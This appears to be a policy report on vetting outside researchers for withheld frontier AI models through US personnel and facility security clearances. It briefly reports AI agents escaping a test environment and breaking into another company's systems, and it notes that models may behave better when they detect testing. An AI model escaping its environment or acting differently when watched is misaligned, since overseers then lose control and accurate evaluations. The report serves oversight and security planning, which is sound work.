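# Security clearances as a way to vet outside researchers who use withheld frontier AI models

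## Why would outside AI researchers need vetting at all?

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their day, and the companies that train them now withhold some of them. A withheld model is an AI model, or a less restricted version of one, that its developer does not offer to the public. Some people outside the company still have good reason to use such models, including outside researchers, who study or test a model but work neither for its developer nor for a government. Somebody has to decide which of these researchers get access. Governments make a similar decision when they choose whom to trust with state secrets, and their vetting process is one option for vetting researchers.

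OpenAI held back a model as early as 2019, when it released its language model GPT-2 in stages because it feared that people would use it for disinformation, according to *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a commentary from the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank. In April 2026, Anthropic limited its Claude Mythos model, and OpenAI its GPT-5.5-Cyber, to approved security partners because both companies presented these models as unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. OpenAI also restricted GPT-Rosalind, a life sciences model, over biosecurity concerns. R&D World's *Why Washington wants a 30-day look at frontier AI before it ships* (2026) reports that Mozilla used Mythos to fix 271 vulnerabilities in one version of the Firefox browser, and that about 50 partners together found more than 10,000 serious flaws that were previously unknown. Knowing about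 such flaws lets defenders repair the software, but it can also let attackers break in.

Developers also withhold models for reasons other than danger. OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 because the US government asked it to, according to the Center for American Progress, a progressive policy institute that considers the request less than voluntary. Every model is also withheld, in the ordinary sense of the word, while its developer is training it or using it only in-house.

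### Why outsiders are still wanted

If no outsider may touch a model, the public has only the developer's word that it is safe. Developers test their own models and know them better than any outsider could, but Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) point out in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* that speed and commercial pressure can leave even well-meaning developers with blind spots. Their paper is not hostile to developers, since it came out of a RUSI taskforce that Google supported. The developers' own industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, also credits outside assessors with independent methods, specialist expertise and a fresh perspective. It says they may be especially useful in classified areas, where a company may lack the data or knowledge to test its model at all.

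Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) argue in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that giving outside testers better access would reduce both false negatives, where a test misses a dangerous ability, and false positives, where testers overstate what a model can do. They describe current access as limited. Two respected testers, Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute, had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in 2025.

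In July 2026, OpenAI's agents (AI models that carry out tasks on their own) escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. One outside team of three researchers investigated, spending six days at OpenAI's offices on seven questions settled in advance. They could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact anything non-public from their report (Goyal, Cen and Ho, *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, 2026). According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), the team had so much material that it handed much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement it rated well below that of human researchers.

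The episode also bears on when outsiders should get access to a model. Outside testers have usually seen only the final version, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face break-in, because the trouble arose much earlier in development. It proposes embedded evaluators, outside researchers who work inside a developer for a time with access close to an employee's. Apollo does this kind of work itself and so has an interest in the conclusion, but the timing of the break-in supports it.

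### A ladder of access

"Access" can mean very different things, and how much vetting a researcher should need depends on which kind the researcher gets. A model's weights are the numbers that make up the trained model, and anyone who copies them can run it. Its activations are the numbers it computes while handling a particular prompt. A checkpoint is a version of the model saved at some stage of training.

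| Rung | What the outside researcher can do | What a bad actor could do |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Queries to a public model | Send prompts and read the answers, as any customer can | Trick the model past its safeguards; collect answers in bulk to train an imitation |
| 2. Queries to an unreleased or less restricted model | Measure what the model can do when it does not refuse | Get help with a cyberattack or a weapon; learn which defences fail before anyone mends them |
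| 3. Internal activations and training checkpoints | Watch the model's inner workings and compare it at different ages | Design sharper attacks on its safeguards; work out how the developer built it |
| 4. Source code and internal discussions | Check how the company trains, monitors and makes decisions | Carry the recipe to a rival or a foreign state; with permission to edit, plant a hidden flaw |
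| 5. Copyable weights | Run and alter the model on other machines | Strip out the safeguards, then use, sell or publish the model for good |

The gap between the third rung and the fifth depends partly on engineering. A checkpoint consists of weights, so downloading one puts a researcher at the top of the ladder, but a researcher can examine it on the developer's own servers without reaching that rung. Charnock and colleagues describe interfaces that let evaluators use many of the deeper tools without holding the weights. If such an interface works well, the developer has less to fear from the person using it.

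Permission to read a model's internals also carries different risks from permission to change them, which a single ladder of access levels doesn't show. Hurel and colleagues rated each kind of access against each kind of risk. Read access to a model's internals scored high for theft and accidental exposure. Write access, which lets someone alter the model, scored high for tampering, defeating safeguards, repurposing the model for harm, and access that persists after permission expires. Plain queries scored high only for defeating safeguards. The ratings are expert judgements, which the taskforce calls indicative.

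Researchers need the higher levels of access for some purposes. A capable model may detect that it is being tested and behave better than it otherwise would, so Apollo Research (2026) asks for access to model internals. Goyal and colleagues cite an earlier exercise in which a team with a model's weights and training data uncovered a hidden objective, while a team that could only send queries did not. Their own experiments, which trained small neural networks to act as auditors and varied how much access each had, gave more mixed results. Access to internals was decisive for detecting whether a developer had doctored the evidence. More data and computing power helped more than access did in estimating whether a model treated two groups unequally. Access to one layer of internals made the difference in catching lies, and further layers added little. The first two experiments used small classifiers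 and the third used four openly available language models, so the results should not be applied directly to frontier systems. Still, they suggest that a good deal of useful research could be done with lower levels of access, where the case for vetting is weaker.

Until recently, the fourth rung was mostly for staff. OpenAI has since opened part of it to four outside groups, named in its November 2026 *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the company as offering them checkpoints, source code, training data and talks with its researchers, depending on what each evaluation needs.

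### What could go wrong

A developer cannot reverse the theft of a model's weights. In February 2023 Meta sent LLaMA, then a frontier model, to outside researchers it had approved, but the complete model, including its weights, still ended up on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. A slower method, called distillation, requires only the lowest level of access: someone queries a model at great length and trains an imitation on the answers. OpenAI said in 2025 that the Chinese company DeepSeek may have done this to OpenAI's models.

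A company's secrets are easier to take than its model weights, because a person can remember them. These secrets include training methods, the design of the computing systems and the list of attacks that currently work. US prosecutors charged a former Google employee in 2025 with stealing trade secrets about the company's AI computing centres. That employee was an insider, and an embedded evaluator roughly becomes one too. Charnock and colleagues note that evaluators who review several companies might also pass know-how from one to another without meaning to.

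A malicious tester could also misuse the model's capabilities. Testing whether a model could help with a cyberattack may require a "helpful-only" version, which does not refuse requests, and the tester could use that version to carry out the attack. People can already misuse publicly available AI tools, however. Anthropic has disclosed that a criminal who had not been admitted as a researcher used Claude Code, its programming tool, in attacks that may have reached 17 or more organisations. Vetting guards only against the extra harm that a less restricted model makes possible, beyond what people can do with public tools.

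Sabotage means changing the model, or the systems around it, so that it later behaves in ways the developer did not intend. Unlike a trick that gets one forbidden answer and lasts only for that session, a change to the weights affects everyone who uses the model afterwards. Laboratory research shows that such tampering is possible, but real cases are harder to find. The taskforce's main example is WormGPT, a criminal chatbot that its maker built on an openly available model, which is quite different from an evaluator corrupting a developer's system.

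People can expose sensitive material without meaning to. A contractor for Anthropic left a folder of guidance on training its models open to anyone, though the press found no sign that anybody had abused it. In 2025, thieves stole the digital keys of a chatbot that many companies had connected to their customer records, and used them to copy data in bulk. The chatbot supplier's staff had not betrayed their customers. A loyal researcher who failed to secure a laptop could expose a developer to the same kind of theft.

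These cases come from Hurel and colleagues, who say that many of them do not concern outside evaluation. In none of them does a known evaluator set out to harm a developer, although whoever put LLaMA on BitTorrent may have done so. Companies disclose few incidents, so the record may be incomplete, but Charnock and colleagues also think leaks by evaluators are unlikely. The argument for vetting therefore rests more on the harm a single betrayal could do than on any history of betrayals. This argument is reasonable at the fifth rung but weak at the first.

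The taskforce lists security screening of staff as a control against theft and vetting of outside parties as a control against harmful use. It also suggests tiers of access that depend on "clearance or scope of evaluation". For accidental exposure, it instead recommends secure working environments, training and agreed procedures.

### Three questions in one word

"Vetting" covers three questions that call for different evidence. The first is who the person is: whether the name is real, whether the stated employer exists, and whether someone else is behind the application. Documents and records can settle most of this. The second is whether the person is trustworthy. The vetter has to use the person's past conduct, debts, loyalties and ties to predict how they will behave under temptation or pressure. The third is whether the person is competent, which other specialists usually judge. A researcher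 must be able to design a sound test and handle dangerous material without losing control of it.

A person can pass one check and fail another. A biologist with a genuine passport and a spotless record may never have secured a computer properly. Someone who is very good at breaking safeguards may be easy to identify but have a past that would alarm any investigator. Sometimes one check is also used in place of another. RUSI reports that in June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including the company's own employees, from two of its models. The order treated nationality, which is a fact about who someone is, as if it settled whether the person could be trusted.

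For now the developer commonly answers all three questions itself, through trusted-access programmes for selected users or case by case. In many of OpenAI's new assessments, according to Mother Jones, the company approves each member of the visiting team, so it has a say in who examines it. An outside body could take over some of that work, and the state is the most elaborate one available.

Classified information is information that a government has formally marked as damaging to national security if it gets out. A security clearance is a government's decision that a person is eligible for access to classified information up to a stated level. To see a particular piece of information, a cleared person must also have a need to know, which means that their work requires it. A facility clearance is a government's decision that an organisation is eligible to do classified work.

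All four terms presuppose secrets that a government owns or has marked. A withheld model is usually a company's commercial property, and the people who want to study it may be academics, staff of small non-profits, citizens of other countries or open critics of the company. Could a system that governments built to protect their own secrets give developers enough reason to trust these people with access?

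## How does a person get a US security clearance?

A researcher needs a sponsor to request a US security clearance and cannot apply for one directly. The sponsor must be a federal agency or a cleared contractor (a company that the government has approved for classified work), and must have a job that requires access to classified information. *The Personnel Vetting Process*, a guide by Walsh, Beaghley and colleagues that the research institute RAND produced for the US government, sets out six steps. The applicant gets a conditional offer and a sponsor, fills in a questionnaire, undergoes a quick screening and then a full background investigation, and waits for an official to decide. Finally, if the decision is favourable, automated checks continue for as long as the person holds the job.

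The national rules cover consultants, outside experts and people working on government grants as well as civil servants, so an academic could in principle qualify. But the applicant's work must require classified information, so studying an unclassified commercial model would not be enough. As a rule, the applicant must also be a US citizen.

Since 2018 the government has been replacing its clearance forms, types of investigation and periodic rechecks under a reform called Trusted Workforce 2.0. Some of the replacements have barely started, so anyone who applied in 2026 would go through a mix of old and new procedures.

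### The levels

The three levels of clearance correspond to the damage that a leak could reasonably do to national security: "damage" for Confidential, "serious damage" for Secret and "exceptionally grave damage" for Top Secret. Walsh and colleagues describe access to Sensitive Compartmented Information (SCI) as an add-on, though people often take it for a fourth level. It gives people who already hold Top Secret access to compartments of intelligence, one at a time.

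The Department of Energy, which looks after US nuclear weapons, has its own names for clearances. Its L authorisation corresponds roughly to Secret and its Q authorisation to Top Secret. Both also give access to some Restricted Data, the legal category for information about nuclear weapons and the material inside them, though a Q holder can see far more of it than an L holder. The department has replaced its older criteria for trusting someone with the national guidelines that other agencies use.

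The government investigates people more deeply for higher clearance levels. At the Energy Department, a Secret-level authorisation requires a "Tier 3" investigation and a Top Secret-level one requires the deeper "Tier 5", according to *Interim Security Clearance* by ClearedJobs.Net, a job board for cleared workers. The government is reducing this five-tier system to three tiers (low, moderate and high). In April 2026, the FBI became the first agency approved to investigate under the new standards, according to the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026). The council, which runs the reform, expects every investigating agency to make the change by the end of September 2027.

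### The questionnaire and the investigation

For decades, applicants for a clearance have filled in Standard Form 86 (SF-86). The White House budget office approved a successor, the Personnel Vetting Questionnaire, in November 2023. It combines the SF-86 with the forms for less sensitive jobs, and Federal News Network's *Goodbye SF-86* (2024) reports that it takes a new approach to marijuana, mental health and foreign connections. ClearanceJobs' *Drug Use and Involvement Excluding Marijuana in the New Security Clearance Application* (2024) says that all the drug questions are in the only one of the form's four parts that everyone must complete.

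New applicants were still filling in the SF-86 online in March 2026, according to ClearanceJobs Blog's *Security Clearance Process*. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), which carries out more than 95 percent of background investigations, began using the questionnaire that will replace it in April, but only to update the files of people it had already vetted. By the end of June, DCSA had collected a little over 300 of the new questionnaires. The Performance Accountability Council aims to have the new form in use for all vetting by September 2027, so a researcher who found a sponsor this autumn would most likely fill in the SF-86.

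Lying is the worst thing an applicant can do on either form. Officials can overlook much of what applicants admit, but they can refuse a clearance solely because an applicant deliberately left something out. In *Personnel Vetting 101 Applicant Toolkit* (2026), a companion guide to frequent questions, Walsh and colleagues warn that hiding drug use can do more harm than the drug use itself.

An investigator then checks the answers against records and databases and, at the higher levels, also interviews the applicant and people who know the applicant. A former intelligence official writes in Homeland Security Newswire's *Security Clearances Don’t Determine Whom a President Can Trust* that investigators may question employers, neighbours, friends and family, among others, on subjects including jobs, money, travel, foreign contacts, crime and drugs. Most agencies do not use a polygraph, but the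 CIA does, and some other intelligence and law enforcement agencies may require one for particular posts.

The investigator reports what turns up and has no say in the outcome.

### Working before the answer arrives

Because investigations take a long time, agencies often let people start work before the investigation ends. After an initial review of the questionnaire and some database checks (credit, identity, citizenship, police records), an agency may grant interim access, which current rules call "temporary eligibility". DCSA's *Interim Clearances* states that DCSA routinely considers every applicant from a cleared contractor for interim access. With some exceptions, interim access covers the same information as the full clearance at that level, and it generally lasts until the investigation ends.

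Officials can withdraw an interim clearance whenever the investigation turns up something significant, and ClearanceJobs' *What Is an Interim Security Clearance* notes that the applicant can't appeal. The government doesn't have to explain its decision, although the applicant can request the reason under the Privacy Act. A person who doesn't get interim access may still get the full clearance later.

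Interim access can also last longer than intended. In January 2025 President Trump authorised interim Top Secret access, including SCI, for up to six months so that officials in his new administration could begin work. Homeland Security Newswire relays a press report that one close aide, who may have been among them, then worked in the White House for more than a year without completing the normal process. An interim clearance shows only that a first check found nothing alarming, so it would give a developer much weaker evidence of trustworthiness than the word "clearance" suggests.

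### Thirteen guidelines and one overall judgement

Adjudication is the decision to grant or refuse a clearance. A trained official makes it, although 39 agencies had adopted software for simpler cases by mid-2026. All agencies apply the *National Security Adjudicative Guidelines* (June 2017), better known as Security Executive Agent Directive 4 or SEAD 4, which the reform has not yet replaced. The Security Executive Agent is the Director of National Intelligence, acting as the head of clearance policy.

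| Guideline | What adjudicators worry about |
|---|---|
| A. Allegiance to the United States | Support for sabotage, espionage, terrorism or the violent overthrow of the government |
| B. Foreign influence | People, money or property abroad that someone could use to pressure or tempt the applicant |
| C. Foreign preference | Serving another country against US interests, or concealing a foreign passport |
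| D. Sexual behavior | Sexual crimes, or conduct that invites blackmail |
| E. Personal conduct | Dishonesty, rule-breaking, or refusal to cooperate with the vetting |
| F. Financial considerations | Unpaid debts, unfiled taxes, or wealth with no known source |
| G. Alcohol consumption | Drink-driving, drinking on the job, or drinking that impairs judgement |
| H. Drug involvement and substance misuse | Illegal drug use or possession, and misuse of prescription drugs |
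| I. Psychological conditions | Conditions that impair judgement or reliability; counselling alone never counts against anyone |
| J. Criminal conduct | Credible evidence of a crime, with or without a charge or conviction |
| K. Handling protected information | Leaking or mishandling sensitive material, including a company's private information |
| L. Outside activities | Work for others that conflicts with the duty to protect secrets |
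| M. Use of information technology | Entering, altering or using computer systems without permission |

For each guideline, SEAD 4 lists conditions that may count against an applicant and others that may excuse those concerns. The adjudicator is supposed to judge the "whole person" by weighing all the reliable information, good and bad, from a long enough period of the applicant's life. The factors include how serious the conduct was, how long ago it happened, how old the person was, whether they acted freely, whether they have changed, whether somebody could blackmail them over it, and whether it is likely to happen again.

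Adjudicators can deny an application because of problems under a single guideline, even if the applicant does well on the others. Eligibility must be "clearly consistent" with the national interest, and adjudicators must resolve any doubt against the applicant, so the government does not have to prove that the applicant is dangerous. However, an agency can grant a clearance with conditions, such as regular financial statements or counselling, or waive a serious problem when the benefit of having the person clearly outweighs the risk.

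### How an AI researcher might fare

Suppose the applicant is an American who tests AI models for a small non-profit. Her parents live in India, she writes papers with a friend in Shanghai, a British foundation pays part of her salary, and she uses cannabis at weekends. An adjudicator would have questions about all of this, even though most people wouldn't call any of it criminal and it might seem unremarkable in California.

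**Relatives and co-authors.** Contact with foreign family or colleagues counts against an applicant only if it creates a "heightened risk" of pressure or manipulation. For the parents, that depends largely on where they live, what they do, and how strong the daughter's own ties to the United States are. The Shanghai friendship would probably get closer attention, because adjudicators must consider whether a contact's country is known to target Americans for sensitive information. Walsh and colleagues stress that there is no blacklist of countries and that dual citizens don't have to give up a second passport.

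Even knowing whom to list can be difficult. Applicants must report foreigners with whom they have close or continuing contact and to whom they are bound by affection, influence, obligation or "common interests". A regular co-author seems to qualify and a stranger met once at a conference does not, but many other contacts are harder to classify. Housemates of any citizenship can also matter if living with them creates the same kind of risk as a foreign contact does.

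**Foreign grants and outside work.** SEAD 4 doesn't single out research grants, but its Guideline L covers any service, paid or unpaid, for a foreign organisation, and its Guideline B covers ties that might tempt someone to pass on protected technology. The British grant would therefore raise the question of what she owes the foundation in return. It would be easy to defend if she owes only a published paper, and harder if she has to share her results with the foundation first. A security office can review and approve the arrangement, or she can end it, but failing to mention it would be worse than either.

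Besides foreign money, Guideline L lists work for any organisation, including American ones, "engaged in analysis, discussion, or publication of material on" intelligence, defence, foreign affairs or protected technology. Read literally, that describes many AI policy institutes and perhaps her own employer. Such work is not banned, because the underlying concern is a conflict with the person's security duties. But people who publish about powerful technology are the ones a developer would want as outside testers, and they would have to explain that work to get a clearance.

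**Cannabis use** is the clearest obstacle. The Bond Amendment, which took effect in 2008, bars agencies from granting or renewing eligibility for anyone who currently uses a controlled substance unlawfully, and agencies cannot waive the ban. It covers cannabis users even in states where the drug is legal.

In April 2026 the Justice Department moved state-licensed medical marijuana and approved medicines containing marijuana from Schedule I, the strictest of five federal lists of controlled drugs, to Schedule III. The law firm Arnold & Porter, in *Any Re-Leaf for Security Clearance Holders and Applicants* (2026), concluded that this has no practical effect on clearances, because Guideline H covers drugs on all five lists. That is a law firm's reading, not a ruling, but it is consistent with the position officials have taken so far. In a 2026 decision, the Defense Office of Hearings and Appeals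 (DOHA), which hears clearance disputes, cited a 2021 memorandum in which the Director of National Intelligence stressed that federal law on marijuana had not changed.

If the applicant has stopped using cannabis, adjudicators look at how often she used it, how recently she stopped and whether she intends to start again. She can help her case by signing a statement that she will abstain and that any lapse is grounds for revoking the clearance. SEAD 4 sets no fixed waiting period, though Walsh and colleagues say that some agencies want a longer period of abstinence. Her partner's continued cannabis use at home may also come up.

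**Money.** Adjudicators generally don't worry about debts that the applicant is paying on time, such as a student loan or a mortgage, and they make allowances for people who fell behind because of illness or job loss. They are more concerned about someone who ignores creditors, gambles or doesn't file tax returns, partly because a person short of money is easier to bribe. Sudden wealth also needs an explanation. A researcher who made a fortune from shares in a former AI employer can explain it if she has kept the paperwork.

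Some AI safety researchers get around safeguards as part of their job. If they do this without the system owner's permission, it could count as unauthorised use of a computer system under Guideline M. SEAD 4 was written before chatbots were in wide use, and it gives no guidance on whether tricking a public model against its terms of service falls under that guideline. Guideline K could also count against a former employee of a developer who gave internal documents to the press, because it covers a company's proprietary information as well as government secrets.

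The researcher would first have to give up cannabis. Her parents probably would not keep her from getting a clearance, and the rest would depend on the details and on which agency was deciding. Walsh and colleagues acknowledge that agencies may differ in which risks they accept.

### From eligibility to access

A favourable decision only makes a person eligible for access. Before they can see classified information, they must also hold a position that requires it, have a need to know the particular information, receive any security briefing that goes with it, and sign Standard Form 312, the government's non-disclosure agreement for classified information.

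If the person moves to work that doesn't need classified information, the clearance can go inactive. Eligibility lasts for a set period, during which a new sponsor can have the clearance reactivated.

### Watching people afterwards

Until recently the government reinvestigated cleared people every five to ten years and relied largely on them and their colleagues to report trouble in between. DCSA retired those periodic reinvestigations at the end of June 2026, with a few exceptions. Continuous vetting has replaced them, with computers regularly checking records about each person. Walsh and colleagues list seven kinds: terrorism, foreign travel, suspicious financial activity, crime, credit, public records, and information specific to the agency. The sensitivity of the post determines how many of these checks apply.

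People still have to report changes in their own lives and worrying behaviour in colleagues. They also have to fill in the questionnaire again. DCSA's *Changes to the Five-Year Update Criteria* (2026) requires contractor staff at every level of clearance to do this every five years, which for some is more often than before.

When a check finds a possible problem, the system produces an alert, and staff decide whether it matters. ClearedJobs.Net's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 and NBIS* reports about 1.13 new alerts worth acting on per hundred enrolled people in the last three months of 2025. A person doesn't automatically lose their clearance because of an alert. The adjudicator considers, among other things, whether the person reported the problem first, told the truth about it and got help. The agency may then close the matter with a warning, or suspend access while it decides.

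The new system has gaps. Walsh and colleagues write that all federal employees, contractors and service members are now enrolled, but the Performance Accountability Council put the figure at 78 percent in mid-2026 and does not expect to reach everyone until September 2028. Many of those not yet enrolled seem to be in less sensitive jobs that involve no classified information. The council rated its own progress on managing risk as "poor", citing delays in improving continuous vetting. Investigators also have to spend time following up alerts, which helped push DCSA's open investigations from about 101,000 to 121,000 in one quarter.

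It is also unclear from outside how well the agency handles the alerts. *Contractors Seek DCSA Metrics on Continuous Vetting* (Jamison, 2026) reports that contractors complained and asked for figures, and that DCSA was gathering more information on how its staff manage and resolve alerts.

### Moving between agencies

In principle, one agency should accept another's clearance decision, a policy traditionally called reciprocity and which reformers call Transfer of Trust. The second agency may still add its own requirements, such as a polygraph or a medical examination, so a researcher whom the Pentagon has cleared could face further checks before working with an intelligence agency.

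Records don't yet transfer smoothly between agencies either. DCSA told contractors in April 2026 that agencies had no established way to recognise one another's continuous vetting. If DCSA can't confirm that a newcomer is already enrolled, it asks for another questionnaire. A central database was meant to support transfers by June 2026, but the Performance Accountability Council moved its forecast to September.

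### What to do about a refusal

If an agency proposes to deny a clearance, the applicant gets a statement of reasons, which sets out the facts that concern the government and the guidelines they fall under. The next steps depend on the applicant's employer. An outside researcher would most likely apply through a contractor, and contractor staff have long had the firmest procedure, under the Department of Defense's *Defense Industrial Personnel Security Clearance Review Program* (1992).

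The applicant replies in writing, admitting or denying each allegation. The reply can also include evidence of what has changed, such as proof that a debt is paid or a clean drug test. The applicant can then ask for a hearing before one of DOHA's administrative judges, or let a judge decide from the written record. At a hearing, the applicant may bring a lawyer, call witnesses and challenge the government's evidence. Any doubt still counts against the applicant, so disputing the facts may not be enough, and much of the applicant's effort goes into persuading the judge that an admitted problem is over.

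The losing side can take the case to an appeal board but cannot submit new evidence at that stage. The Energy Department runs a similar system for its own authorisations. Its *Procedures for Determining Eligibility for Access to Classified Matter* (2016) explains that new evidence is kept out of appeals because a judge at a hearing can question witnesses and consult a psychologist about it, and an appeal panel is the wrong place for that.

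Military personnel and civil servants at the Pentagon had weaker hearing rights until this year. DCSA, which had investigated them, also held their hearings. In February, the general counsel of the Department of War, as the Defense Department now calls itself, found in *Legal Determination* (2026) that this broke a presidential order under which people must be able to appear before someone other than the investigator. He also found that DCSA had failed to meet requirements on the right to a lawyer, witness testimony and timely disclosure of evidence. He declared the decisions from those hearings void and sent the cases to DOHA. Contractor staff already had their hearings there, so the ruling did not change their procedure.

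Even a fair hearing has limits. The same memorandum preserves the power of the head of a military service or defence agency to suspend or deny access at any time on national security grounds, and SEAD 4 itself creates no right to go to court. The procedure is also open only to people who have been refused a clearance. A researcher whom no agency or contractor sponsored receives no statement of reasons and has nothing to appeal.

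## What must a research organisation do to hold a facility clearance?

When a researcher works for an outside organisation, the government has to clear the employer as well as the researcher. It does this through the National Industrial Security Program, which a presidential order set up in 1993 to replace agencies' separate schemes. DCSA, which conducts most background investigations, runs the programme for the Pentagon and 35 other agencies. According to *Industrial Security* (2026), a Government Accountability Office audit for Congress, DCSA oversees more than 12,500 cleared facilities.

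The programme's rules are in Part 117 of Title 32 of the Code of Federal Regulations (32 CFR Part 117). The current text is the *National Industrial Security Program Operating Manual (NISPOM)* (2020) on eCFR, the government's online edition of its regulations. The rules cover universities and other non-commercial bodies as well as defence companies. The "classified contract" that brings an organisation into the programme can also be a grant, a licence or a research agreement with a federal laboratory.

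### An organisation, not a building

Despite its name, a facility clearance covers a legal entity, such as a company or a university, and gives it no right to keep classified material on its premises. Officials call a cleared facility "non-possessing" if it has no classified material or classified computing on site. Its staff go to a government site or another contractor's offices to see classified material.

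A SCIF (Sensitive Compartmented Information Facility) is a room or building that the government has accredited, under a separate intelligence directive, for its most tightly held intelligence. An organisation can hold a facility clearance without having a SCIF. Even a Top Secret facility clearance doesn't give an organisation access to that intelligence, because officials must decide separately whether it is eligible.

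This difference would determine how much an AI evaluator had to build. If a model were classified and the testers queried it at the developer's secure site, the evaluator could remain non-possessing. If the testers copied the weights to their own servers, the evaluator would also need approval to store classified material and to run classified computers.

### From sponsor to inspection

eCFR's *Entity eligibility determination for access to classified information* requires a federal agency or an already cleared contractor to sponsor an organisation for a facility clearance. The organisation cannot apply for itself, and it must need classified information to meet a legitimate government requirement. A sponsor can act as early as the bidding stage if bidders need to see classified information. As with a personal clearance, a developer's wish for reassurance about its testers is not enough.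 The rules also forbid contractors from advertising their facility clearances, so an evaluator couldn't use one to promote itself to developers.

The organisation must exist under US law, be located in the United States and have a record of honest dealing. It must then fill three posts:

- The senior management official has ultimate authority over the organisation's operations and stays accountable for security.
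- The facility security officer supervises the protective measures from day to day.
- The insider threat program senior official runs the programme for detecting harm by people with authorised access, whether they act on purpose or through carelessness.

All three must be cleared to the same level as the organisation and, except in unusual cases, must be US citizens. Under eCFR's *Procedures*, one employee can hold more than one of the posts, which helps a group of ten people.

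Other leaders may count as key managers. DCSA identifies them from an organisation's legal and governance documents, according to its *How to become a cleared facility* (2019). DCSA can require these people to get clearances or let the board formally exclude them. To exclude a director, the board must declare that the director will not have classified information and is in no position to harm the classified work.

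The insider-threat programme must combine any information that might point to a problem, which can include personnel, security and computer records. DCSA's (2026) minimum standards for contractors include a written plan. Cleared staff take awareness training before they see anything classified and every year afterwards.

After granting the clearance, DCSA generally reviews the organisation every 12 or 18 months, sometimes without notice. The organisation must also inspect itself at least once a year, and its head must certify in writing that it did so and fixed any problems it found. GAO reports that in fiscal year 2025 DCSA carried out more than 4,600 reviews and recorded 815 security violations, including cases where classified information ended up on an unclassified system. A facility clearance is therefore evidence that an organisation has security controls and that DCSA checks them,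 but the controls sometimes fail.

Small evaluators might also get less attention than those figures suggest. In 2019 DCSA set up a National Access Elsewhere Security Oversight Center, partly to reduce the workload of its regional staff. Judging by its name, the centre might oversee non-possessing evaluators. People in all 12 of GAO's focus groups of DCSA staff complained that it had too few employees and did little to reduce risk.

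Organisations need further approval only if they have to store classified material. They must then keep it in government-approved safes, vaults or specially built storage areas, and guard against people carrying classified material in or out without permission. An organisation that runs classified computers must also appoint a trained and cleared manager for them. Since January 2026, contractors that follow DCSA's procedures have been able to approve their own open storage areas, according to ISOO's *National Industrial Security Program Policy Advisory Committee (NISPPAC) Meeting Minutes* (2026). ISOO, the Information Security Oversight Office, supervises the programme from the National Archives.

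### Foreign ownership, control or influence

Before clearing an organisation, DCSA checks whether foreign interests could influence it. The government-wide test, in eCFR's *Foreign ownership, control, or influence (FOCI)*, is whether a foreign interest has the power to direct or decide the organisation's affairs in a way that could expose classified information or damage the classified work. That power can come from shares, contracts or a say in who sits on the board.

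For this purpose, anyone who isn't a US citizen or national is a "foreign interest". That includes permanent residents, whom US export law does not treat as foreign persons.

The organisation declares its foreign ties on form SF 328. DCSA can still grant a clearance to an organisation that declares ties. It weighs all the ties together, along with factors such as the foreign country's record of spying on the United States, its security agreements with Washington and the sensitivity of the information. At ISOO's March 2026 meeting, an industry representative complained that the form's question about agreements with foreign persons was so broad that companies spent months gathering details of irrelevant commercial arrangements. An evaluator that tests models for several foreign clients would have to answer the same question.

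If DCSA finds foreign ownership, it can choose among several remedies. The examples in the table come from DCSA's *Mitigation Agreements*.

| Remedy | When it may suit | What it involves |
|---|---|---|
| Board resolution | A foreigner owns a small stake with no right to a board seat, such as a British holder of 10% | The board names the owner and certifies every year that the owner is kept away from classified information |
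| Security control agreement | A foreign owner can appoint a director but doesn't control the organisation, such as a Danish company with 25% | At least one cleared US citizen joins the board as an outside director; access to classified information is not limited |
| Special security agreement | A foreign owner effectively controls the organisation | The owner keeps a minority voice on the board; Top Secret and some other material generally requires a finding that access fits the national interest |
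| Proxy agreement | A foreign owner effectively controls the organisation, and a special security agreement would not be enough | The owner hands its votes to cleared US citizens who act independently; access is not limited |

Even a 5 percent foreign holding can require a remedy, according to lawyers writing in Corporate Compliance Insights. The outside directors and proxy holders must live in the United States and have had no previous involvement with the organisation or its foreign owner. Under any of the three agreements, the board needs a permanent security committee, and the organisation needs a technology control plan, which sets out how it will keep non-citizen staff and visitors away from information they are not authorised to see. Arranging a remedy can take about a year, according to an undated Department of Defense estimate.

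If foreign influence comes through money, DCSA can ask an organisation to renegotiate a loan, reduce its foreign income, or show that it could survive without foreign support. It can also accept a separation between the staff who do classified work and everyone else.

### A small evaluator with foreign ties

A US non-profit that tests AI models might have twelve staff and five directors, one of them Canadian and another British, and get 40 percent of its budget from a foundation in London. It has no shareholders, so the remedies for foreign ownership would not fully suit it. DCSA would more likely use the measures for other kinds of foreign influence.

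The two foreign directors normally couldn't get clearances, so the board would have to exclude them. That should be manageable if each has one vote out of five and neither supervises the testing. It would be harder to exclude a chair who sets the research programme. If the executive director were foreign, the non-profit would probably need new leadership, because the senior management official must have both a clearance and ultimate authority.

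The London grant is harder to judge, because the rules mention foreign income but not donations specifically. In the closest comparison, lawyers at Holland & Knight (2024) say that a company must report a major foreign contract that brings in substantial revenue, and must deal with the influence it creates. A grant that provides 40 percent of the non-profit's income looks similar. The non-profit would have a better case if the foundation gave general support than if it approved individual projects or saw results early. DCSA might still ask the non-profit to find other sources of income, and a small charity would struggle to replace that much money.

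A foreign parent would make a clearance harder to get and keep. The parent could not hold a US facility clearance, so it would need a US subsidiary. If the parent controlled the subsidiary's board, it would probably have to accept a special security agreement or a proxy agreement. The subsidiary generally could not share an office with its parent, and DCSA would have to approve how it separated their networks. Any services one provided to the other would also need an approved plan. These conditions would be awkward for a research group whose offices share staff, code and testing methods.

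DCSA can grant a limited clearance for a single contract, without the usual remedies, if the parent's country has an industrial security agreement with the United States and an agency says that the organisation's access is essential. Some of the subsidiary's key managers may then be citizens of that country, but the security officer may not. DCSA cannot grant this clearance if a foreign government owns or controls the organisation and the work involves Top Secret or similarly protected information.

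### A university that bars secret research

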